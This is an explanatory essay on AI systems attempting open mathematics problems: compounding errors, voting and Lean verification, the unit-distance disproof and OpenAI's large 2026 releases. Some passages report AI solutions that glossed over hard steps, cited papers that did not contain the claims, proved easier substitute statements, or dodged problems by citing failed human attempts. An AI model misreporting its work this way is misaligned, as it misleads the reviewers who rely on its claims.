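Now suppose the model checks its work, catches 90% of its errors and fixes those correctly. At 99% accuracy, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error rises to about 37%. A second check that caught 90% of the remaining errors would raise that chance to about 90%. In practice the second check would probably catch fewer, because errors that survive a first check tend to be hard to see.

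The formula assumes that one error ruins the argument and that the model never goes back. In real runs, errors often do less damage. A model can find a contradiction on page ten, return to page four and try something else. Some false steps are easy to repair, and some turn out to be unnecessary. Errors also cluster. If a few runs contain most of the mistakes, more of the others will be free of errors than the formula predicts from the same average accuracy.

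Real runs can also do worse, because some steps are harder than others. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the AI solutions in June tended to work through routine parts in meticulous detail and skip over the most difficult ones. Sometimes a solution attributed the key claim to "standard arguments" or cited a paper that did not contain it. The referees found an explicit counterexample to a lemma that one attempt at Problem 3 depended on, and all three recommended rejection.

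An argument with 999 routine steps at 99.99% accuracy and one hard step at 10% has an average accuracy of 99.9% per step, for which the table gives a 37% chance of success over 1,000 steps. The true chance is about 9%, mainly because the hard step alone limits it to 10%. A check that catches 90% of errors overall may be of little use here if most of the errors it misses are at that step.

A model that accepts a false lemma while writing a proof may accept it again while reviewing the proof. Feng and colleagues found that a model catches more flaws when it is given a finished solution without the thinking behind it, so withholding that thinking from the checker may be a partial remedy. Using a different model as the checker is another, though different models can share a mistake.

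### Errors that cause more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the 2025 paper with the earlier result on voting, uses the same arithmetic to question whether AI progress is slowing. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, the longest task it can complete with probability s is about ln(s) / ln(p) steps. With s at 50%, raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases that length from 69 steps to 693. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would look like a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, which is the illusion in the title.

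To test this, the researchers separated carrying out a plan from making one. They gave models a list that matched words with numbers. At each turn they named some words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller models were almost perfect on a single turn.

But accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, which the simple formula does not allow for. One possible cause was the growing amount of text the models had to handle. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers changed the record of previous turns to contain more or fewer wrong totals. Models made more new errors when the record contained more old ones, even when its length was the same. Making the models larger did not remove the effect.

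This is plausible because a language model continues a text in keeping with what came before, so a record full of mistakes is more likely to continue with another mistake. For long reasoning, this means p is not constant, since an error can lower the accuracy of later steps that do not logically depend on it.

Thinking models, which reason before answering, were much less affected by their earlier errors and could carry out far more steps in a single turn, with GPT-5 completing more than 1,000. Compounding error is therefore not a fixed limit on language models, and training that rewards correct final answers seems to encourage behavior that counters it.

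However, a running total is much easier to keep correct than a research proof. A model that suspects a mistake can add the numbers again, but recalculating will not expose a false lemma that the model has no reason to doubt. In the attempt at Hairer's question, for example, the later reasoning followed correctly from a false starting point, so more careful work on the later steps would not have saved the proof.

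### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took the opposite approach and tried to stop any error from reaching the next step. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A model that averaged one error per million moves, without correcting its errors, would finish without a mistake only 35% of the time.

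The researchers' system, MAKER, used separate language model calls for each move. Each call received only the current position and chose only the next move. MAKER made several calls for the same move, chose the winner by vote, and passed it on. Each call started afresh, so it was not shown the mistakes of earlier calls.

Suppose that voting continues until one answer is k votes ahead, and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the votes are independent and each is correct with probability p, the wrong answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ). With 99% accuracy and a required lead of three, this probability is about one in a million, and the whole puzzle would be solved about a third of the time. Requiring a lead of four raises the success rate to about 99%, because each extra vote required reduces the error rate roughly a hundredfold.

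MAKER completed all the moves without an error. It settled most steps in the first few votes, and the number still undecided then fell exponentially, so later votes added little to the cost. A few steps took noticeably more votes than the rest. This was a warning sign because, if a position makes the model prone to error, repeated votes are no longer independent and may agree on the same mistake. The researchers reduced this problem by discarding responses that showed signs of trouble.

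The method works because the puzzle divides into steps that the system can check separately. The player knows the general strategy from the start. Each position has one correct next move, so MAKER can easily check whether two votes agree. The next call needs only the resulting position. None of the million calls requires a new idea, and a short conventional program can solve the same puzzle.

Research proofs rarely divide up like this. Two mathematicians might continue a proof in different ways and both be right, so a vote between their next lines would not be a useful check. A step may also be true but useless, which might become clear only twenty pages later. Many attempts may also make the same mistake at the hard step, as with the approach to question 7 that could not work. MAKER is good evidence that AI can complete a task of a million steps if someone already knows how to break it down.

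### What Lean changes

For mathematics, Lean can replace the vote. The model writes its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. If a step fails, the model gets an error message and can try again. The program accepts the proof only when every step passes, however confident the model was.

With a perfect check after every step, a model that is right 99% of the time needs an average of about 1,010 attempts (1,000 / 0.99) to complete 1,000 steps. At 50% accuracy, it needs about 2,000. Errors still take time and money, but they no longer accumulate. This calculation assumes that the model can eventually find a correct version of each step and that the steps lead to the theorem. If the model has no chance of finding the key step, the checker will reject its attempts until the budget runs out.

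Adamczewski and Bloom's test on open conjectures illustrates this limit. In the official run, 66 of GPT-6 Astra's 68 attempts reached the spending limit without submitting a proof that Lean accepted. Lean did not supply the missing ideas. But because it can check a proof that no person has read, nobody had to referee 66 plausible proofs to learn that these attempts had failed. In February, specialists had to read the models' answers closely to discover that eight of the ten questions were still unsolved.

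Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is the one that people wanted. Nelson's question 2 in the first round required one object that works in every case. Some attempts instead found a separate object for each case, which is much easier and was already known. The difference is like that between "everyone has a mother" and "one person is everyone's mother". If a model had stated and proved the easier version in Lean, Lean would have accepted the proof.

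Lauren Williams's question 3 would be even harder to state safely in Lean. It asked for a random process with a given long-run behaviour, but did not allow the process's rules to use the formulas that describe that behaviour. The models' best attempts used a standard recipe that relies on those formulas and works for any target, so Williams considered them trivial. The restriction concerns how the process is described, so a process can satisfy every ordinary mathematical condition in the question and still miss its point.

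OpenAI released its results in October and soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. To confirm this, someone who knows the subject has to read each formal theorem and the definitions it uses, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. Agreeing on the formal statement before the run starts prevents the model from substituting an easier problem.

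## The unit distance conjecture: what one long chain of thought contains

The First Proof referees judged proofs without seeing the reasoning behind them. For one famous problem, OpenAI has published both the proof that an unreleased model found in May 2026 and an abridged version of the chain of thought that led to it.

### Erdős's question

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by picking a longer distance in the grid, then shrinking the grid until that distance equalled one. The distance √1105 works well because 1105 is a sum of two squares in several ways, including 4² + 33² and 23² + 24². Each point well inside a large grid has 32 other grid points at exactly that distance.

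The number 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and each of these primes leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by another prime of this kind doubles the number of partners, but it also lengthens the distance, so the grid needs more points. The best balance gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, log log n increases very slowly but without limit, so the extra exponent shrinks towards zero.

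Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. The best proven upper limit, n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* disproves the conjecture. For infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1, where δ is a fixed positive number. The proof gives no value for δ, but OpenAI (2026) reported in its announcement that Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, had shown that δ = 0.014 works. The grid's extra exponent is roughly 0.69/log log n, which stays above 0.014 until n has about 10²¹ digits, so testing small arrangements on a computer would not have revealed the improvement.

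### How the construction works

Mathematicians write the grid points as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this number system 5 is not prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies one unit from zero and so gives a direction for a step of length one. With t suitable primes there are 2^t ways to choose one factor from each prime's pair, and each choice gives a different direction.

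The model kept the same primes and enlarged the number system, whereas Erdős had used more and more primes, which get larger. A number field extends the fractions by adding solutions of a polynomial equation, and its degree measures the size of the extension (adding i gives a field of degree 2). *A digestion of unit distance constructions* explains that the same t primes can split into as many as Dt factors in a field of degree D. These form Dt/2 pairs, which give 2^(Dt/2) choices without larger primes.

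The points now have many coordinates. The proof takes the points inside a bounded region and keeps one complex coordinate of each, which maps them to distinct points in the plane. If f is half the degree, the number of points n is at most e^(Bf), and each point has on average at least e^(γf/2) partners, where B and γ are positive constants. The average number of partners is therefore at least n^(γ/(2B)), a fixed power of n.

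For this to work, the chosen primes must keep splitting throughout an infinite sequence of fields, and other quantities that work against the construction must not grow too large. One of these is the class number, which measures how far a field is from having unique factorisation. In 1964 Golod and Shafarevich showed how to build infinite sequences of this kind, known as class field towers.

### Quick ideas, and a near miss on page 8

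An AI wrote the prompt, which asked the model to prove or disprove the sharper bound n^(1 + C/log log n). The prompt did not hint at the answer, and partial progress did not count.

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* is 125 pages long. In the first six pages, the model goes quickly through many ideas.

| Idea | Pages | Why the model dropped it |
|---|---|---|
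| Placing separate copies of the grid side by side | 2, 4 | This adds points but no partners per point |
| Adding up freely chosen steps of length one | 2 | It gives about n log n pairs, fewer than the grid |
| Using the corners of regular polygons as directions | 2 | There are too few directions for the points required |
| Proving the conjecture from known theorems about circles | 2, 5 | These theorems stop at n^(4/3) |
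| Copying dense examples from finite number systems | 5–6 | They do not carry over to real distances |

The model briefly tested algebraic number theory on pages 2 and 3, then made it a main line of work on page 6, after trying to prove the conjecture. It had written that it could assume all coordinates were solutions of polynomial equations, but that those equations might have enormous degree, which made the fact useless for a proof. It then wrote that the degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

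By page 8 the model had most of the main idea. It considered a fixed prime that splits completely in fields of higher and higher degree, and calculated that the prime 2 would give a number of pairs close to n². This contradicts the n^(4/3) upper bound, so the model wrote "That cannot be right" and looked for something it had missed that would lower the count. On page 9 it described the kind of tower that the final proof uses, but it expected the sizes of the factors to cancel the gain and did not pursue the idea.

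This objection was partly mistaken. The model had added a penalty for cases where a number and its conjugate (its mirror image, as 2 − i is to 2 + i) differ in size. But its example on page 8 was a CM field, a type of number field in which the two are always the same size, so the penalty was zero. The model does not apply this fact to the construction until page 39 of the published chain.

### Thirty pages of detours

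From page 13, the model worked on a different source of directions, the units of a field. A unit is a whole number of the field whose reciprocal is also a whole number of the field. In certain fields, many units lie at distance exactly 1 from zero, and a rough count suggested that using them would beat Erdős's bound.

The model treated this as a probable error. It wrote that the "apparent mistake needs locating, not just noting" and checked the parts one at a time. It found that different points could not land on the same spot, that most steps stayed inside the point set, and that the total stayed below n^(4/3). The remaining gap was that it had no theorem guaranteeing enough small units.

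It returned to the units several times before page 36 and stopped at the same gap each time. In between, it tried to prove the conjecture and also tried elliptic curves and polynomials. Some of this was repetition, such as rejecting separate copies of the grid again on pages 17 and 26.

On page 28 it calculated that increasing the degree in the ordinary way brought no benefit, because the gain and the loss grew together. It then returned to the case where one small prime keeps splitting, which it called a "dangerous thought". This time it estimated that the factors would be so large that the result would fall short of Erdős's grid.

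### The turn on page 39

The model returned to fields of increasing degree on page 38, while looking for a way to raise the constant C. On the next page it considered dividing a number by its conjugate in a CM field. The quotient has length one in every coordinate, however large the original number is. This removed the objection from page 28.

The next paragraph begins "Suppose optimistically" and assumes that the factors of a fixed prime are all actual numbers. In a general number field they are ideals, sets of numbers that stand in for missing prime factors, and an ideal may not correspond to any single number. Assuming the factors were numbers, the model found a fixed power of n. It also checked the result against the n^(4/3) limit and found that the primes 2 and 5 would break the limit, but larger primes would not.

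In the next two pages, the model tried to remove the assumption. Ideals fall into h classes, where h is the class number. If two products of ideals are in the same class, their ratio is an actual number, but its length may not be one. On page 41 the model concluded that such ratios were not enough. The final proof solves this by dividing the ratio by its conjugate, which always gives a number of length one. Of the 2^m products, at least 2^m/h must share a class, so there are still plenty of directions.

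Page 41 also contains the averaging argument that the final proof uses to choose the bounded region. A possible obstacle in the model's earlier reasoning was that the points might be spread very unevenly in the high-dimensional space, but averaging over all positions of the region made this irrelevant. On page 42 the model tested the new method on an older family of fields and recovered Erdős's bound, as expected.

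In the final answer, the model gets enough directions by building the fields from ℓ primes and letting the number of splitting primes grow like ℓ². The logarithm of the loss from the class number grows only like ℓ log ℓ, so the gain from the splitting primes outweighs the loss once ℓ is large. Nine mathematicians discuss the result in a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues. One of them, Arul Shankar, judged that after the "Suppose optimistically" paragraph the model "honed in on the proof quite methodically".

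### What OpenAI did not publish

Some news reports confused the model's chain of thought with its final answer. Noqta's *OpenAI Reasoning Model Disproves 80-Year-Old Erdős Math Conjecture* (2026) describes a "125-page proof", but that is the length of the chain of thought. The final answer takes about three pages. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that OpenAI did not release the model's original output. This is true of the chain of thought, but OpenAI's proof paper reprints the final answer word for word.

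OpenAI calls the published chain a "rewritten summary", so readers can't tell how much working it leaves out or whether a given phrase is the model's own. They also can't estimate time from length, since one paragraph might cover a minute or a large part of the run. Some of the repetition might come from summarising the original in pieces. The summary is probably a more reliable guide to the order of ideas than to their pace. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist and another of the companion paper's authors, said that much more thinking might lie behind each written step.

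OpenAI reported that it was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and that an AI grading system rated the model's answer to the unit distance problem as very likely correct before any person studied it. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. Outside mathematicians then confirmed it.

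OpenAI did not say how many hours the run took, how many tokens it used or what it cost. It also did not say how many problems were in the collection, how many times the model attempted this one, or how often the grading system had approved a wrong proof. The companion paper says that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", which rules out a conversation but not separate failed attempts. OpenAI later published a chart of how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute, but the announcement doesn't convert those amounts into hours.

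Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist who co-wrote the companion paper, warned that one success does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Any comparison of AI hours with human years on this problem therefore lacks data on the AI side.

### Whether the idea was new

The individual tools were old. Alon and colleagues trace the argument about ideal classes to work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and the towers with splitting primes to Golod, Shafarevich, Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Researchers had already used class field towers to build error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres. Wood complained that OpenAI's paper did not properly credit the closely related work.

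The new step was to let the degree grow while keeping the primes fixed, and to apply this to a problem in the plane. Sawin explained that this was hard to see because someone who replaces Erdős's number system with any other fixed field and adds more primes just gets Erdős's bound again, and so has no reason to try a sequence of fields. The model reached much the same result on page 28 but still asked about a fixed prime.

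Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself, using many fields of limited degree. He had considered increasing the degree, but found it a "very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. He suggested that AI may be able to explore such approaches for longer without being overwhelmed.

The authors differed mostly in emphasis. Shankar credited current models with "original ingenious ideas". Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, called the use of number theory elegant and clever. Thomas Bloom, who had put the problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems a month earlier, saw the result as a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of the old construction. He was less surprised when he learned that it was a counterexample, since a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed powerful new geometric tools. Asked whether the result teaches anything new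 about the problem, he answered "a moderated yes".

Gowers tried to estimate the difficulty by asking how many hints an expert would need. His first two were to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best known construction. Sawin added a third, which was to use fields of increasing degree but keep the primes bounded. Gowers thought that even if an expert needed more hints, the full list would be fairly short. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 solution of Erdős's related problem on distinct distances would need a longer list. He would still have recommended the unit distance paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

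The first hint helped a lot because hardly anyone doubted the conjecture. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered disproving it. Bloom believes that most human effort went into trying to prove the bound. Such a consensus can matter a great deal. In a case documented by Anthropic, a solver built an unverified argument from number fields, then declined to assert the result because it was "far more likely to indicate an undetected error than to be true".

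So the 80 years are a poor measure of what the run replaced. Wood believes that if the companion paper's experts had set out to find a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's. But she points out that nobody had a reason to assemble that group. Her estimate may be too optimistic, since she made it after seeing the answer and Tsimerman had already tried and failed. The run replaced both the decision to look for a counterexample and a long exploration that few people would have thought worth their time.

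### What mathematicians added

The companion paper contains a shorter proof. The model had used many splitting primes, and Sawin saw that one was enough if the construction used high powers of its factors. In one example the only splitting prime is 101. This version gives an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, enough to disprove the conjecture but far below Sawin's later 1.014. The day after OpenAI's announcement, the blog post *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) aimed to raise the exponent further by giving different primes different weights.

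Sawin also examined two related problems, distinct distances and unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles to using the method on either.

It did help elsewhere. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that a set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. Their counterexample is in the real numbers, and the version for whole numbers remains open. Bloom had already thought about the problem quite a bit. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he told New Scientist that people try harder once they know something might be possible.

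## Single runs of one to three hours on hundreds of open problems

The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture worked from one prompt, without further human guidance. AI also settled several other old problems from single prompts in 2026, and in October OpenAI published results on 372 problems. That many cases make it possible to estimate how often a short run succeeds and how much work people had actually put into the problems.

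### One prompt from an amateur

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave one of Erdős's problems to GPT-5.4 Pro. He knew nothing about the problem's history, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*.

The problem is about primitive sets, sets of whole numbers above 1 in which no number divides another. The set {6, 10, 15} is primitive, and so is the set of all primes. Erdős gave each set a score by adding 1/(a log a) for every number a in it, so {6, 10, 15} scores 0.093 + 0.043 + 0.025, or about 0.16. He proved that the scores have an upper limit and conjectured that the primes have the highest score, about 1.64. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician now at Stanford, proved the conjecture in 2022 as part of his doctoral thesis.

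Large numbers add less to the score. Erdős guessed that when every number in the set is large, the highest possible score falls towards exactly 1. Lichtman tried to prove this too and got stuck, like everyone before him. Price pasted this question into ChatGPT, and the answer contained a proof.

Tao said that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". They had all started with much the same sequence of steps. The model started with a formula well known in related areas that nobody had thought to use on this problem. Tao suspects the problem was easier than it had seemed. He and Lichtman see other uses for the method, although Tao said it was too early to judge its long-term significance.

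Price contributed the prompt and almost no mathematics, but other people had to work on the result. Kevin Barreto, a second-year undergraduate at Cambridge, saw that the answer might be important and alerted experts. Lichtman called the raw proof "actually quite poor" and said that an expert had to sift through it to understand it. He and Tao then shortened it.

Price and Barreto had been giving Erdős problems to ChatGPT since late 2025, at first picking them at random. Scientific American does not report how many of their prompts failed, so the failure rate cannot be calculated from its article.

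### A prompt that ruled out giving up

Later in 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which several mathematicians had proposed independently in the 1970s. The conjecture is that any network of points joined by lines, if it has no bridge, has a collection of loops that together pass along every line exactly twice. A bridge is a line whose removal would cut the network in two, and no loop can contain one.

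In a cube, for example, the borders of the six faces are loops, and every edge lies on exactly two of them. The same idea works for any bridgeless network that can be drawn on a flat page without crossing lines, so the difficult cases are the networks that can't be drawn this way.

Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the proof never needs more than eight loops. This must mean eight sets of loops, because a chain of a hundred triangles joined at their corners needs separate loops for each triangle.

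The system was GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which ran 64 agents in parallel and finished in just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. The agents' combined running time was therefore at most 64 hours, equal to eight working days of eight hours each.

OpenAI also published the prompt, much of which was meant to stop the model from giving up. It told the model to assume that a complete proof existed, and forbade it to answer that the conjecture was open or to search the internet to find out whether it was. Partial results, surveys of earlier work and explanations of why the problem was hard did not count as answers. The prompt also told the model to spend at least eight hours on the problem "before even thinking of returning or giving up".

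Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that most of the prompt was there to make the model put in the necessary effort. Many mathematicians have found that models respond to open problems by citing people's failed attempts instead of trying to solve them.

The rest of the prompt organised the agents. Most were not told which approach looked most promising, so that they would not all follow it. Other agents checked each candidate proof against a list of typical mistakes, such as treating any closed path as a proper loop or simplifying a network in a way that creates a new bridge.

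This is human help, even though it all came before the run. Whoever wrote the list knew how proofs of this conjecture tend to go wrong. The instruction to assume a proof existed was also a bet that the conjecture was true. On the unit distance problem, the same instruction would have misdirected the model. If no proof had been within reach, the run's 512 agent-hours (64 agents for eight hours) would have been wasted.

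Thomas Bloom called the result "a very nice proof" and thought that people could have found it in the 1980s. The proof is short and needs no new theory. He traced its main ideas back at least to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI's paper did not cite. Bloom assumes this earlier work strongly influenced the model, because models usually start on a problem by looking for everything written about it.

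Bloom suspects that nobody had found the proof because its main step has a small, counterintuitive twist. He imagines a mathematician trying the natural labelling of the network, finding that the algebra fails, and concluding that the problem could not be that easy. The model instead "keeps trying small variations". If he is right, the hour-long run replaced some patience and optimism rather than 50 years of theory building.

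### How much time experts had spent

Nobody records the hours mathematicians spend on open problems, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Sutherland pointed out that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which reinforces the reputation. A supposedly hard problem may therefore have an easy solution that few people looked for. Noga Alon, however, said that the cycle double cover conjecture had received considerable attention over the years, and mathematicians had proved many special cases.

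Mowshowitz quotes an anonymous insider who is impressed by AI results in other fields but less so in their own, where they know that "dan is the only one who seriously tried the problem in the last decade". The remark is a joke, but it is probably close to the truth for some problems on these lists.

For other problems it is clearly wrong. Henry Yuen, a quantum computing theorist, spent a couple of years of graduate school on one of the problems that OpenAI's model solved in August. It concerns games in which two players answer a referee's questions without talking to each other. Suppose the best players win one round 90% of the time. If they played 100 rounds one after another, with fresh questions each time, they would win them all with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. In parallel repetition, each player gets the questions for all 100 rounds at once and can use all of them when choosing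 each answer, so the chance of winning every round may fall more slowly as rounds are added.

Ran Raz proved long ago that the chance of winning still falls exponentially for ordinary players. Yuen wanted to prove the same for players who share entangled quantum particles. In 2016 he proved a weaker result, that the chance falls at least polynomially, and always meant to return to the problem. A month before OpenAI's announcement he tried it on GPT-5.5, which made little progress. The successful proof starts where Yuen's paper stopped and adds techniques from other fields, so the run built on his years of work and replaced only what remained to be done.

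The October release included problems on which people had spent whole careers, so neglect cannot explain the results on them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, has worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he has known her. Another of the problems had occupied a whole subcommunity of researchers.

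Bloom expects AI to settle more conjectures that need only existing theory "plus a lot of patience and belief". But he thinks these are probably a small proportion of all open problems, and nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

Nate Silver, a statistician and writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked what human mathematicians would have achieved with the same resources and strong incentives to concentrate on proofs. This is the right comparison, but nobody has made it. Mowshowitz guesses that extra money would do little in the short term, because good mathematicians are few and already motivated, and those who moved to a new area would need years to learn it.

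### Ten results in August

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, there had been no progress on any of the main questions for at least a decade. One result gave new upper limits on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. Another settled Ehrhart's volume conjecture, about the largest possible volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. The model also found the first example of a non-sofic group, roughly an infinite system of symmetries that finite systems cannot approximate.

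The cost per solution is unclear. OpenAI's announcement gave the roughly $2,000 in tokens as a total for the solutions, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) took it to mean less than $2,000 for each problem. So the average is either about $200 or up to $2,000 per solution. Both figures cover only finding the arguments. They exclude preparing the manuscripts, which people then did using the model, and writing Lean versions of the proofs, which the model did.

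Willison also noticed that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on but not solved. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent much on each.

The only figure for the number of attempts is a rumour. In his blog post *OpenAI, updated* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that a source had heard OpenAI tried something like 500 problems to get its ten solutions. Calegari didn't know how close the source was to the company, but the number was within the range he expected.

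If the rumour is right and every attempt cost the same, each published result cost as much as 50 attempts, somewhere between $10,000 and $100,000. But the model's success rate could be higher than ten in 500, because OpenAI called the ten a selection, and a reader of Calegari's blog had heard that the company had plenty of unreleased results. Calegari replied that he didn't know what difference those results would make.

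A test by the mathematician Levent Alpoge shows how much the choice of problems matters. He gave the ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within 24 hours. On Ehrhart's conjecture, the two models found essentially the same argument.

If only about 2% of the problems OpenAI tried had yielded solutions, a comparable model would be unlikely to solve five out of ten new ones. Alpoge's ten were different because another model had already solved them all. He gave Fable no hints, but his choice of problems excluded hundreds that it might have tried without success. The price of a successful run does not include the work of finding out which problems a model can solve.

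The critic Gary Marcus complained that OpenAI had no control group. Mowshowitz agreed that it would have been more responsible to give Sol, the older model, the same problems and a similar budget. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the August success came from a better model and how much from trying so many problems.

### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, from a newer internal model. This time it also said how many research problems it had attempted, about 4,000 according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Most of these runs were therefore closer to one continuous line of work than the 64-agent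 run on the cycle double cover conjecture was.

Each result took ChatGPT Pro about three hours of thinking on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes run, in which thousands of agents worked for days, needed far more.

According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so the unit distance disproof is not typical of these runs. The prompts are public only for the ten results that come with summaries of the model's reasoning, so outsiders cannot see whether the other prompts suggested a method.

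Leech and colleagues count 90 problems the model had results on that also appear in an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI's 4,000 included that whole list, the model had results on 18% of the listed problems but only about 8% of the others. This would count against the view that AI mostly solves neglected problems. However, OpenAI may have tried only part of the list or put more effort into the listed problems.

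### Counting the failures

The runs produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9.3%. If each failed attempt used as much computation as the average successful one, all the attempts together took 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, or about 32 hours per result. The table repeats the calculation with stricter definitions of a result.

| What counts as a result | Number | Share of the 4,000 problems | Computation per result, in hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
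|---|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% | 32 |
| A full solution, by OpenAI's account | about 234 | 5.9% | 51 |
| A result with a complete Lean proof four days after release | about 156 | 3.9% | 77 |

These figures are only illustrative because OpenAI published an average only for the successes. Failures may well have taken longer, since a run can stop once it has a proof but may otherwise continue until it reaches its limit. If each failure took six hours, the total running time per published result, including failures, would be about 62 hours. But OpenAI could also have stopped hopeless attempts early. If each failure took an hour and a half, the total would be about 18 hours.

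The machine keeps its advantage on the problems it solved even when failures are counted. Seventy-seven hours is about two working weeks, and people had failed to solve many of these problems for decades. At Leech and colleagues' rough prices, each published result would cost about $1,100 to $11,000 with the failures included, which is less than many universities pay a researcher for two months.

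But for someone who cares about one particular problem, a run has only about one chance in eleven of producing anything publishable, if that problem resembles OpenAI's 4,000. Running the model eleven times would not guarantee a result, because most of the failures may be on problems that it cannot solve in runs of this length.

The success rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but a harder set of problems would be enough to explain the difference. The rise from the rumoured 2% in August to 9.3% in October may reflect a better model, but the October total includes special cases, whereas OpenAI presented the ten August results as major.

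### Errors that spread from one paper to another

A single sign error caused all three of the proofs that OpenAI withdrew to fail, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had borrowed. First Proof's referees had found many such errors within single proofs, but when papers build on each other, one error can also invalidate several results.

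Other results in the release have the same weakness. One 62-page paper is about a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. For solutions in whole numbers, mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can. Attempts to extend that proof to fractions stalled because nobody found a suitable way to pick out the whole numbers among them. The model's proof avoids this step but relies on two other papers from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about it.

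OpenAI had made 14 repairs by then, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Including the withdrawals, 17 proofs had known problems, a small number for such a large release. But 17 is only a lower limit, because four days is too short to read 722 papers closely and more than half of the results had no complete Lean proof.

### Which October results contain new ideas

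Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is perhaps the clearest case of a new idea. If it is true, then for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than known methods do is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. One example is Max Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many lines as possible running between them. A known fast method always gets at least about 88% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard.

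Proofs in this area often encode each possible answer as a long string of bits, so that checking a few random bits will usually expose a false one. Moshkovitz, whose messages Aaronson quotes, found that the model had invented "a completely new bizarre code", built up recursively, instead of using either of the standard codes she would have expected. She still thinks a proof with a more natural code may exist.

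Moshkovitz had trouble judging the rest of the paper, which she called so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. It cites earlier work without explaining why that work applies, even where known results seem to rule that out. She had to ask Astra to piece together basic claims scattered through the text. Mathematicians have since begun rewriting some of the October papers for human readers.

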